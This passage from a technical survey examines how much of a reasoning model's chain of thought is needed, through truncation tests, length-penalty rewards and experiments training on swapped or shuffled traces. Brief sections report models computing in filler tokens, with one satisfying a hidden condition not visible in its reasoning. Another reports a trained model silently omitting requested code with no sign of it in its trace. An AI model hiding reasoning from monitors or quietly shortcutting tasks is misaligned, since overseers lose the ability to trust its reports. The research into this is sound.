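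A more basic problem is that the measurement starts after the first step, so a model that can answer with no reasoning gets a critical point of 1, the same as a model whose first step contains the whole solution. In the seating problem, the first step only sets up the calculation, so the reader had to do the arithmetic without writing it down. On GSM8K, the median critical point is 1 for all four models, which would be unsurprising if large models can solve many school problems directly.

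In most traces, Qwen3 needed only its opening step to reach the answer. GPT-4o-mini, the outside reader, usually needed many more steps, so the opening step often didn't contain the answer in a form that another model could use. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is better at reading its own style, but it may also have worked out the answer from the question. GPT-4o-mini saw the question too and could have solved some of the easier problems without the trace, so even the lower ratios of 31% to 60% may be too high.

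*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) did test stopping before the first step, using two Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 200 GSM8K problems. After the first step, the models could give the right answer to only 3.5% of the problems they eventually solved, and accuracy rose gradually with each further step. These are ordinary models that write short solutions, so the results could differ from Zhai and colleagues' because the models are weaker, because their traces contain less padding, or both.

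Forced answering can also make text look more necessary than it is. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) examined prefixes from which a model reached the right answer if it continued freely but failed if it had to answer at once. In 59% of these failures, the model wrote just one or two characters, as though the prompt had cut off its usual evaluation, and in 30% it gave an intermediate result. Letting the model answer freely can make text look less necessary than it is. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that models stopped very early continue reasoning in the answer section. The 64-token limit prevents most of that.

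Zhai and colleagues also tested deleting a single step and keeping the rest. This changed the answer for 0.9% of steps on MATH-500 and 4.1% on GSM8K. The test is weak evidence of padding, although they call it stricter than truncation. If a trace contains an essential step twice, deleting either copy changes nothing, and the later steps usually state the answer anyway. For QwQ-32B, the judge could recover the answer every time from the last 5% of a trace.

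### Stopping at a fixed point

Rules that don't need the reference answer give a more practical estimate. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cut traces at tokens where the model was very unsure what to write next. The most aggressive cut removed 67.4% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by 8.6%.

*CALM* (2026) tested a rule that seems safer. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave trial answers while it was reasoning about olympiad problems, and stopped once consecutive trial answers agreed. Accuracy was 46.0%, compared with 56.4% for the full traces, so the later text corrected many answers on which the model seemed to have settled. Letting the model continue but blocking words that tend to set off another round of thinking saved 19.9% of the later tokens, at about the same accuracy as the full trace. (Other methods decide when to stop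 with a probe that reads the model's internal activations.)

A fixed token budget does far worse on hard problems. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports that forcing a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer after 4,096 tokens lowered its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 54.2% to 25.0%. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that cutting Qwen3-4B off at 2,048 tokens, without asking for an answer, lowered its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 62.4% to 31.9%. The limit cut off 93.3% of responses. The model partly kept its accuracy only on MATH-500, where short solutions often suffice.

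Earlier work found that the padding comes mainly after the first solution. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites a study in which models like o1 had the right answer in their first solution in over 92% of cases, while later solutions took up about 40% of the tokens. Cutting the reasoning after the first solution would save those tokens, but cutting it at 2,048 tokens often stops the model before it has completed any solution.

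### A reward for short correct answers

Training can teach a model to write less, which avoids cutting a trace in the middle of an argument. Fatemi and colleagues' second training phase did this without a length term, but most methods put one in the reward. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \mu}{s}\right)\right)$$

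where ℓ is the length of the response, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct responses to the same question, and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.2, a correct response of average length scores 0.90, one that is a standard deviation shorter scores 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer scores 0.85. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length. Because the reward compares lengths only within a question, it doesn't penalize a hard question for needing more text than an easy one.

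They trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems, with values of α from 0 to 0.4. Plotting accuracy against length gives a trade-off curve: a larger α generally produced shorter responses and lower accuracy. For the model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over five test sets, the curve includes a point with half the tokens and a loss of less than 5% in accuracy. The savings varied greatly with difficulty:

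| Benchmark | Tokens saved | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16% | 3.3 points |
| MATH500 | 37% | 2.2 points |
| GSM8K | 65% | 1.7 points |

In theory, the penalty need not reduce accuracy. Arora and Zanette prove that the best possible policy under this reward always gives the shortest correct response. The proof assumes that training can set the probability of each response to each question separately. A real model learns habits that apply to many questions, so the reward does trade accuracy for brevity. Suppose a correct answer scores 0.85 with a long style of reasoning and 0.95 with a short one, and a wrong answer scores 0. If the long style is right 90% of the time, it averages about 0.77, and training favors the short style as long as that style is right more than about 81% of the time.

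The penalty caused only part of the savings. Responses to MATH and AIME problems got shorter even with no penalty (α = 0). Arora and Zanette traced this to the training software, which divided the loss by response length. Once they removed that division, training with no penalty no longer changed response length. This agrees with the earlier argument that the division favors the shorter of two correct responses.

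Another detail of GRPO interacts badly with a length penalty. Suppose all rollouts for a question are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage of the shortest rollout is

$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

which doesn't depend on α. A tiny penalty then pushes as hard as a large one, in groups where the outcome reward alone would not push at all. When Arora and Zanette included the division, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left it out.

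### The Kimi k1.5 reward

Kimi k1.5 used a length reward that also applies to wrong answers. Among the rollouts for one question, let ℓ_min and ℓ_max be the shortest and longest lengths, and define

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 with a length reward, λ, which falls from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. λ is multiplied by a weight and added to the ordinary reward, but a wrong response gets it only if it is negative. With a weight of 1, the shortest response scores 1.5 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the longest scores 0.5 if it is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong. Moonshot used ordinary reinforcement learning first and added the length reward later because it interfered with early training.

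Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025) skipped that first phase in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*. They trained a Qwen2.5 base model with 7 billion parameters on logic puzzles, using the Kimi reward from the start with weights from 0.01 to 1. Responses quickly collapsed to a few words, probably because of how the reward is calculated. When every rollout for a question is wrong, the ordinary reward doesn't favor any of them, but the length reward still scores the short ones higher. A model that fails most questions early in training therefore learns mainly to give shorter wrong answers. A low weight doesn't help in such a group if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, because the division cancels the weight.

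Yuan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the reward, which they say narrowed the model's exploration. They found that under the Kimi reward, the model's responses steadily became less varied in meaning, vocabulary and sentence structure. This happened as the responses got shorter, so the loss of variety could be either a cause or a result of the collapse.

Their alternative, Short-RL, keeps the same formula but restricts the length reward in three ways. Only correct responses can receive it. All correct responses within a set margin of the shortest one (200 tokens on the logic puzzles) receive it in full. The length reward switches off whenever a batch's accuracy falls too far below the best so far. The table gives average accuracy and final response length for the logic puzzles and for five mathematics benchmarks after training on DeepScaleR problems.

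| Length reward | Logic accuracy | Logic tokens | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 2,632 | 47.2% | 3,072 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 9% | 33 | 0.0% | 9 |
| Arora and Zanette | 68% | 843 | 35.5% | 1,537 |
| Short-RL | 93% | 535 | 48.0% | 1,700 |

Arora and Zanette's reward did much more damage here than in their own experiments, which lasted only 100 steps.

### Shorter responses with higher accuracy

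The method GR³ shows that a length penalty doesn't have to cost accuracy. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the ordinary reward R by a factor that falls with length:

$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here ℓ̄ is the average length of the group's responses. They chose α = 0.33, so a correct response scores 0.86 at half the average length, 0.75 at the average and 0.60 at twice the average. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so a group without a correct answer does not train the model to write shorter responses.

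To set α, Li and colleagues looked for the largest value at which a correct response of average length would almost always have an advantage of at least zero. This condition can't be met when every rollout in a group is correct and the lengths differ, because the average-length response then always falls below the group's mean reward. They drop such groups from training.

They trained the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with GR³ and with ordinary GRPO:

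| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4%, 13,213 tokens | 57.1%, 11,079 tokens | 60.1%, 7,923 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4%, 14,032 tokens | 44.7%, 12,540 tokens | 46.9%, 8,582 tokens |
| AMC 2023 | 89.8%, 6,385 tokens | 90.3%, 7,256 tokens | 93.0%, 3,090 tokens |
| MATH500 | 92.1%, 3,994 tokens | 92.1%, 5,006 tokens | 94.0%, 1,764 tokens |

On MATH500, the model wrote less than half as much text and still improved. The gain was less consistent in programming. On LiveCodeBench, the same model used about a third fewer tokens with GR³ than with GRPO but scored slightly lower (41.6% versus 42.4%).

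Li and colleagues attribute GR³'s results to multiplying the reward by a length penalty instead of adding one. An added penalty lets a model score better by being short, whether or not it solves the problem, and the Kimi reward also collapsed in their experiments. But multiplication can't explain the difference between GR³ and Arora and Zanette's reward, which also gives every wrong answer zero. In Li and colleagues' comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Arora and Zanette's reward lowered MATH500 accuracy to 76.0% even with α = 0.01, compared with 87.2% for GRPO and 88.7% for GR³. The √3 calculation predicts such a large effect from such a small penalty, if the comparison divided by the standard deviation. In that case, dropping the groups in which every answer is correct may matter as much as the reward formula.

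They explain the gain over GRPO by arguing that a short response concentrates the reward on the decisive steps instead of spreading it over many tokens that contribute little. No experiment isolates this effect.

Multiplication does matter when the reward isn't simply right or wrong. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, as a chat assistant. The reward came from a model that scores the quality of responses, and such models tend to give higher scores to long ones. With GRPO, responses on the benchmark Arena-Hard grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and the score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. With GR³, responses grew at first but then shrank, and training ended with a score of 92.8 at 1,178 tokens.

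### Text that is useful only during training

Text that a trained model no longer needs may still have been necessary for its training. The check from an earlier example corrects 40% of wrong first answers and makes 1% of right ones wrong. When the first answer is right half the time, the check adds 19.5 percentage points of accuracy. Once training has raised the first answer's accuracy to 95%, the same check adds about 1 point. In a truncation test on the finished model, the check would look almost entirely redundant, even though many of the rewards the model learned from had depended on it.

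Long attempts also supply the successes that GRPO needs. Suppose a hard question has a 5% success rate with long reasoning and 1% with short reasoning. In a group of 16 rollouts, the chance of at least one success is 56% with long reasoning and 15% with short. The model learns nothing about how to solve the problem from a group with no successes. *DLER* reports many such groups under a hard length limit, with all 16 rollouts scoring zero mostly because they were too long. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that a penalty on the whole response shortened the text faster early in training than a penalty aimed at unhelpful steps, but accuracy stayed noticeably lower.

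The developers of Kimi k1.5 and Ring-2.5-1T-Zero both let responses grow before trimming them, which fits this account. Yuan and colleagues' experiments only partly support it. The Kimi reward eliminated all the reasoning, so its failure doesn't show that padding in particular was useful. Short-RL started from the same base model, kept responses 40% shorter on average throughout the logic training, and ended with higher accuracy, so some of the text in ordinary training was unnecessary even at the time. GR³'s success is weaker evidence about early training, because its mathematics runs began with distilled models that could already reason at length.

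### Shortcuts

A length penalty can make a model worse in ways that average accuracy on mathematics doesn't show. Researchers who trained Qwen3-4B with a version of Arora and Zanette's reward found that its accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, but that it took more shortcuts on other tasks. In one test, the model had to count the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text whose only error was "independant". The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had only assessed the text paragraph by paragraph. With 100 attempts per model, a ten-point difference is suggestive but not conclusive. The trained model checked word by word again when asked to work step by step, so training had changed its default method without removing the ability.

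In another test, the model had to move one function out of a class and return the complete code. After a stronger penalty, it often left out the functions that came after the one it had moved, which needed no changes. The reasoning trace gave no sign that the model would leave them out. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later function did need a change, the model returned the full code again.

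Training with the penalty also had a welcome side effect: when the model followed a hint given with a question, the trace more often included a statement that it had relied on the hint.

### The best length

A model's longer responses are often less accurate than its shorter ones. When Zhai and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 responses by length, accuracy was 93.3% in the third- and fourth-shortest tenths and 44.4% in the longest tenth. But hard problems get longer responses, so this doesn't show that length itself lowers accuracy.

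In the ICML paper *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) compared models with different typical response lengths on the same problems. They trained each of three models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, many times, changing only the method of controlling length and how strongly it was applied. One method uses a penalty proportional to both length and the share of rollouts that solve the question, so the penalty is heavier on easy questions.

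In many of these settings, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 when a penalty kept its responses to about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% without the penalty, when they averaged more than 12,000. Doubling the response limit to 64,000 tokens in the final test didn't remove the pattern, so running out of space wasn't the only reason the longest responses failed.

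Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 or 64 responses per problem and checked whether the most frequent answer was right. By this measure, accuracy kept improving with length, even where the accuracy of single responses fell. Suppose a model with shorter reasoning answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right every time, but on the second it gives the right answer four times and the same wrong answer six times. A model with longer reasoning gets the first right eight times and the second right five times, and its wrong answers all differ. Its single responses are less accurate, at 65% instead of 70%, but its most frequent answer is right on both questions instead of only the first. Text that makes single responses less accurate may therefore be worth keeping when a developer samples many responses and uses the most frequent answer.

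Whether accuracy peaks, and at what length, also depends on the model and the task. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose with length over the whole range for two of the three models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues think even the longest responses may have been too short for these problems. *Critical Thinking* (2025), which compared models including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on a range of tasks, found a different best length for every combination of model and task.

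Effort settings, like the three in DeepSeek-V4 and Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, leave part of this choice to the user. In Ring's results, the highest setting helped mainly on the harder competition. But a setting applies to every question until someone changes it, so the model still has to adjust to each one. Length penalties can help with that. Before Arora and Zanette's training, their 7-billion-parameter model wrote more than a page in response to "How much is 1+1?", and afterward it wrote only a few tokens. With α = 0.2, the trained model used 83% fewer tokens on GSM8K but only 27% fewer on AIME.

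## Can reasoning be wrong or irrelevant and still lead to right answers?

The misreading in the log x² trace did no harm because the model dropped it. Researchers have tested much worse faults. They have trained models on traces that belong to other problems, which shows what a model can learn from faulty examples. They have also inserted errors into a trace before letting the model continue. Only the inserted errors test how a finished model copes with a mistake.

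### Mazes solved with traces from other mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random values, so everything they learned came from the training data. Each training example contained a maze, a reasoning trace and a correct path.

Each trace recorded a run of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. At each step it takes the open cell with the lowest value of g + h, where g is the distance from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. It moves that cell to a closed list and adds the cell's free neighbors to the open list. The trace had a short entry for each of these operations, with the cell's coordinates and its values of g and h.

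Because A* has exact rules, a program can check whether a trace is valid. The checker repeats the operations in order and rejects the trace at the first illegal one, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that is not on the open list. It also rejects a trace if its search leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

Valmeekam and colleagues then swapped the traces between mazes. Each maze kept its own correct path but got the search trace of another maze, with a different start and goal. They trained each model on 500,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 new mazes of each of five types. Three types have no loops (Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first, named after the algorithms that generate them). The other two, caves dug by a random walk and grids with randomly placed walls, can have loops. The table gives the percentage of mazes for which each model found a valid path.

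| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

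The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the others or better. The difference was largest for the models trained on mazes with random walls, both on that type of maze and on caves, which they had never seen. Repeating that comparison with different starting values gave the same ranking.

Training on correct traces also did not guarantee valid ones. When the model trained on Wilson mazes found a valid path through a new Wilson maze, its trace was valid 97.7% of the time. The model trained on mazes with random walls managed 81.1% on new mazes of that type, and later training with GRPO raised its accuracy without consistently improving trace validity. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, the share of correct answers with valid traces fell to 51.8% on mazes that needed longer searches than any in the training set.

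Swapped traces may work better than correct ones because a model that relies on its trace can be misled by errors in it. Averaged over the five test sets, 36% of responses from the Wilson model with correct traces contained malformed entries, compared with 10% for the model with swapped traces. The swapped-trace model has to find the path without using the content of its trace, so errors in the trace don't affect its answer. This would explain the advantage over correct traces, but not the much larger advantage over training without traces.

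Models trained on a mix of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on either kind alone. When 25%, 50% and 75% of the traces in a training set of 50,000 Wilson mazes were swapped, the models solved 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% of new Wilson mazes. With only swapped traces, accuracy was at least as high as with only correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. A model trained on a mixture can neither rely on its trace nor learn to ignore it completely.

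The result looks different in a large pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the search written out in sentences:

| Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

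They describe these results as largely consistent with the main experiment, because the model improved greatly over its untrained state even with swapped traces. But it improved just as much with no traces, and on four of the five types it scored lower with swapped traces than with none. Correct traces clearly helped on depth-first mazes. Irrelevant traces therefore helped only models that learned very little from the answers alone.

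### The same swap in school mathematics

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the experiment on iGSM, a generator of synthetic school mathematics problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs of each kind in a manatee, and the task is to find the number of organs in a salt marsh. Each sentence of the trace calculates one quantity from those defined earlier. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 = 16, the remainder when 39 is divided by 23.

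They trained models with 124 million parameters on problems that need up to 15 operations and tested them on problems that need up to 23. A model that always answers 0 would be right about 15% of the time, because a single zero turns every later product into zero.

Besides swapping traces, they put all the tokens in the first sentences of each trace into random order and left the remaining sentences intact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

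| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50% of sentences shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| 100% of sentences shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

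Unlike in the maze result, irrelevant traces made these models slightly worse, with 82% accuracy for swapped traces and 88% for no traces. The 82% average is high mainly because most of the test problems are short. The swapped-trace model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. Beyond the training range, it did little better than always answering 0.

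Shuffling was much less harmful. The lowest setting shuffled 10% of the sentences, rounded up to whole sentences, or 21% of the tokens. Accuracy matched that with correct traces, within the variation between training runs, although none of the model's traces passed the checker. Even with 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model solved three quarters of the 15-operation problems, compared with one quarter for the model without traces. These traces are still relevant to their problems, though partly unreadable, because a shuffled block keeps the problem's names and numbers and the sentences after it are intact.

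Puduppully and colleagues suggest why swapped traces did so much better on unfamiliar mazes than on harder iGSM problems. A new type of maze changes the layout of the same grid, whereas a harder iGSM problem requires more calculations that depend on one another. For those problems, the model needs a correct trace to carry the intermediate results.

### How wrong is an invalid trace?

Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. Among its correct answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. The last figure seems to suggest that almost a third of the right answers came from wrong reasoning. The errors themselves give a milder picture:

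| Error in the trace (23 operations, correct answer) | Traces |
|---|---|
| The checker could not parse the trace | 352 |
| A step used a wrong quantity, but got the right value | 234 |
| A step got a wrong value, which the trace later multiplied by zero | 119 |
| A wrong value reached the answer, which matched anyway | 20 |
| A symbol was undefined, out of order or defined twice | 14 |
| Other errors | 11 |

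In one trace, for example, the model added 7 to the number of cells in each owl instead of the number of organs, but the result was right because both numbers were 0. In another, the checker couldn't parse a step because the model wrote a capital U where it had defined a lowercase u, which a human teacher would probably mark as a slip.

The table leaves out errors that led to wrong answers, so it would contain mostly harmless ones anyway. The arithmetic of iGSM also makes harmless errors unusually common, because with only 23 possible values and many zeros, two different quantities often have the same value. In an ordinary mathematics problem, a wrong quantity would be more likely to change the answer.

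Trace validity also remained a good predictor of correctness. At 23 operations, the model answered correctly in 94% of cases with a valid trace (1,626 of 1,735) and 32% of cases with an invalid one (750 of 2,361). Some valid traces led to wrong answers because the checker verifies which quantities a step uses, but not whether the step combines them correctly.

The maze checker is similarly strict, since a single illegal operation invalidates a trace of thousands of tokens. So when a model trained on correct traces solves a maze with an invalid trace, most of the search may still have been sound. That explanation doesn't apply to swapped traces, which describe a different maze from beginning to end.

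### Needless steps learned from needless steps

The needless computation in Puduppully and colleagues' models closely followed their training examples. One model was trained on valid traces that computed every quantity in the problem, whether or not the question required it. On problems with 15 operations, which contain an average of 2.66 unneeded quantities, it computed 2.45 of them. The model trained on minimal traces computed almost none. When one training trace in ten was minimal, the model computed an average of 1.20.

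The model trained on traces with extra computations was right less often than the one trained on minimal traces at 15 operations (86.5% against 98.8%), but more often at 23 (68.7% against 58.0%). Puduppully and colleagues treat differences of ten points as noise, because two runs with minimal traces differed by that much. The advantage at 23 operations may still be real, because a repeat of the padded training reached 67.0%, while the other minimal run reached only 47.3%. One possible reason is that traces with needless steps are longer, so the model had more practice with long derivations.

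Every training problem asks for the last quantity in the chain of calculations, the one that no other quantity depends on. In another test, Puduppully and colleagues left the training unchanged and kept the text of a problem, but asked for a different quantity. At 20 operations, the share of correct answers with needless computations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in problems with more irrelevant information it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the needless quantities were steps towards the original target, although such steps made up at most 28% of the needless quantities the model could have calculated. The model had apparently learned to calculate towards the end of the chain, which is hard to distinguish from efficient planning when every question asks for the last quantity.

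### Wrong facts in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned pretrained models to answer questions about a text, with mixed results. Each correct trace classified the question and quoted the relevant fact. For example, one question asks where a man worked during his time at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace classifies this as a question about one event during another and quotes the sentence saying that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The incorrect traces contained a wrong category and a wrong fact but were still paired with the right answer.

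They used questions about events that overlap in time (CoTemp), real search queries (MARCO) and simple reading puzzles (bAbI). The table gives the accuracy of the final answers.

| Model and dataset | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
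| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

No kind of trace was consistently best. Correct traces were clearly better than no traces in only one of the seven comparisons, Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, and incorrect traces kept most of that gain. In the other six, even correct traces helped little, so there was little benefit to lose by making them incorrect.

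Bhambri and colleagues go further and conclude that a trace's correctness is independent of the answer's, because they found no statistically significant relationship when they tested the two smaller models, which were trained on incorrect traces. But this doesn't prove that there is no relationship, and the result for one of the two models was fairly close to significant (a test statistic of 2.93, with a threshold of 3.84).

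They also compared the structured traces with text from DeepSeek-R1. Training on DeepSeek-R1's traces gave the best accuracy on CoTemp for every model except Qwen3-8B, while the structured correct traces gave the worst. A hundred participants, who each saw only one type of trace, found the structured correct traces easiest to follow and DeepSeek-R1's hardest. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how well a trace explained the answer at 3.31 for DeepSeek-R1's traces and 4.86 for the structured ones. The two kinds of trace differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why training on DeepSeek-R1's usually gave better accuracy.

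### What irrelevant text can contribute

One explanation for the maze results is that extra text lets the model do more computation. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Each token between the question and the answer, even a meaningless one, adds a position where the model can compute something about the question that later tokens can use. But a long chain of calculations can run out of layers, and the model can then continue only by writing an intermediate result into the text and reading it back. Meaningless text therefore allows more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of them.

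Researchers test this idea by replacing reasoning with filler tokens, such as dots or a count from 1 to 300. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that models trained to use filler can do as well with it on certain tasks as with a chain of thought. But Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, did equally well on common benchmarks whether they used filler or answered immediately.

Later models do benefit from filler tokens, without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt describes making Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems with no written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when a string of numbers preceded the answer. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), he also found that 300 filler tokens raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 34% on questions that require combining three facts.

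*Reading Between the Dots* reports that the gain from filler grows with the amount of filler, then levels off and declines when the filler is very long. A gain alone doesn't prove that the model used the extra positions to compute, because a model might respond to any change in its prompt. But extra computation explains the growth more easily than a reaction to the wording does.

The content of the filler still makes a difference. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on three synthetic tasks. Many improved with filler, by up to 13 percentage points, but the best filler differed from model to model. Claude Opus 4.5 could use filler to satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition while solving its main task equally well. They also tried to train Qwen3-235B to use filler. Reinforcement learning made it strongly favor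 particular filler text, but neither this nor supervised fine-tuning produced a benefit that lasted into testing. So a model can learn to favor certain meaningless text without learning to compute with it, and the presence of padding is not evidence that it helps.

Extra computation alone also can't explain the iGSM results. The models did worse with swapped traces than with no trace, even though the swapped traces supplied many extra tokens and, in one version, exactly as many operations as the correct trace. This is consistent with the limit on what meaningless text can do, since filler should help least on problems that require a long chain of calculations.

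Training on swapped traces may also have taught the models how the maze grid works, since the search record of another maze still shows which cells are neighbors and how distances change from cell to cell. Training on 500,000 solutions without traces evidently did not teach this. The benefit would then come from the training rather than from the text written before each answer. Making a swapped-trace model answer without its trace would help distinguish these two explanations, although the unfamiliar format might also lower its accuracy.

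Valmeekam and colleagues favor consistent form as the explanation, and it accounts for why mixing correct and swapped traces does harm. Bhambri and colleagues similarly suspect that their student models learned the structure of the traces and ignored the content. But a training set with no traces is also consistent, and the model trained on it solved only 10% of the Wilson mazes. Something other than consistency must therefore explain why traces help, even if consistency can keep them from doing harm.

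Most of the other results can be explained by the partial information that flawed traces still contain. Shuffled traces keep numbers and whole sentences, and many invalid iGSM traces contain the right values under the wrong names. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and others in which prompt examples with wrong reasoning steps kept most of the benefit of correct ones, but only if the steps were relevant and in a sensible order.

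The traces of large reasoning models also contain information that other models can use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models progressively longer portions of traces from 12 reasoning models and let them finish the problem. Some models' traces helped much more than others'. Excluding portions in which the correct answer had already appeared changed the ranking little, so the small models were not just copying it. But the most helpful traces tended to come from the less accurate reasoning models. The traces of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked eleventh.

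These findings limit what the swapped traces can prove about a model like DeepSeek-R1. The swapped traces show that a small model can learn to write irrelevant text and still give right answers, with a clear benefit in one domain and a slight loss in another. A large model differs because its pretraining makes language meaningful to it and reinforcement learning favors traces that help. Its reasoning could still be irrelevant in places, but showing that requires tests on its own traces.

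### Mistakes inserted into a trace

The simplest test is to change a model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and others did this in 2023 with models that predate current reasoning models. Puduppully and colleagues summarize the results: cutting or corrupting a model's reasoning often left the answer unchanged, though how often depended on the task. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* adds that cutting the reasoning made the least difference to larger models.

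However, a model can keep the right answer after its reasoning is corrupted simply by copying it, if the trace still ends with a line stating that answer. Corruption tests that leave this line in place mostly measure copying. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were right 95% and 99% of the time when the steps were wrong but the answer line was right. When the steps were right but the answer line was wrong, they were right only 40% and 35% of the time.

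The effect on the answer also depends on the type of mistake. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 models of very different sizes complete mathematical reasoning with an inserted fault. An arithmetic error reduced small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, and larger models' accuracy by much less. Skipped steps reduced small models' accuracy by about 10%. Superfluous steps reduced accuracy by 0% to 6%, even in the smallest models. Needless text thus harms accuracy far less than a wrong calculation does, so an outcome reward does little to discourage it.

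Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran the most extensive of these tests on reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They took 600 competition mathematics problems that nine open models had all solved, stopped each model's trace at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and changed the text there. The changes included adding a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the opening of an unrelated trace. The model then continued from each changed trace eight times, and they counted it as robust if at least five of the answers were right.

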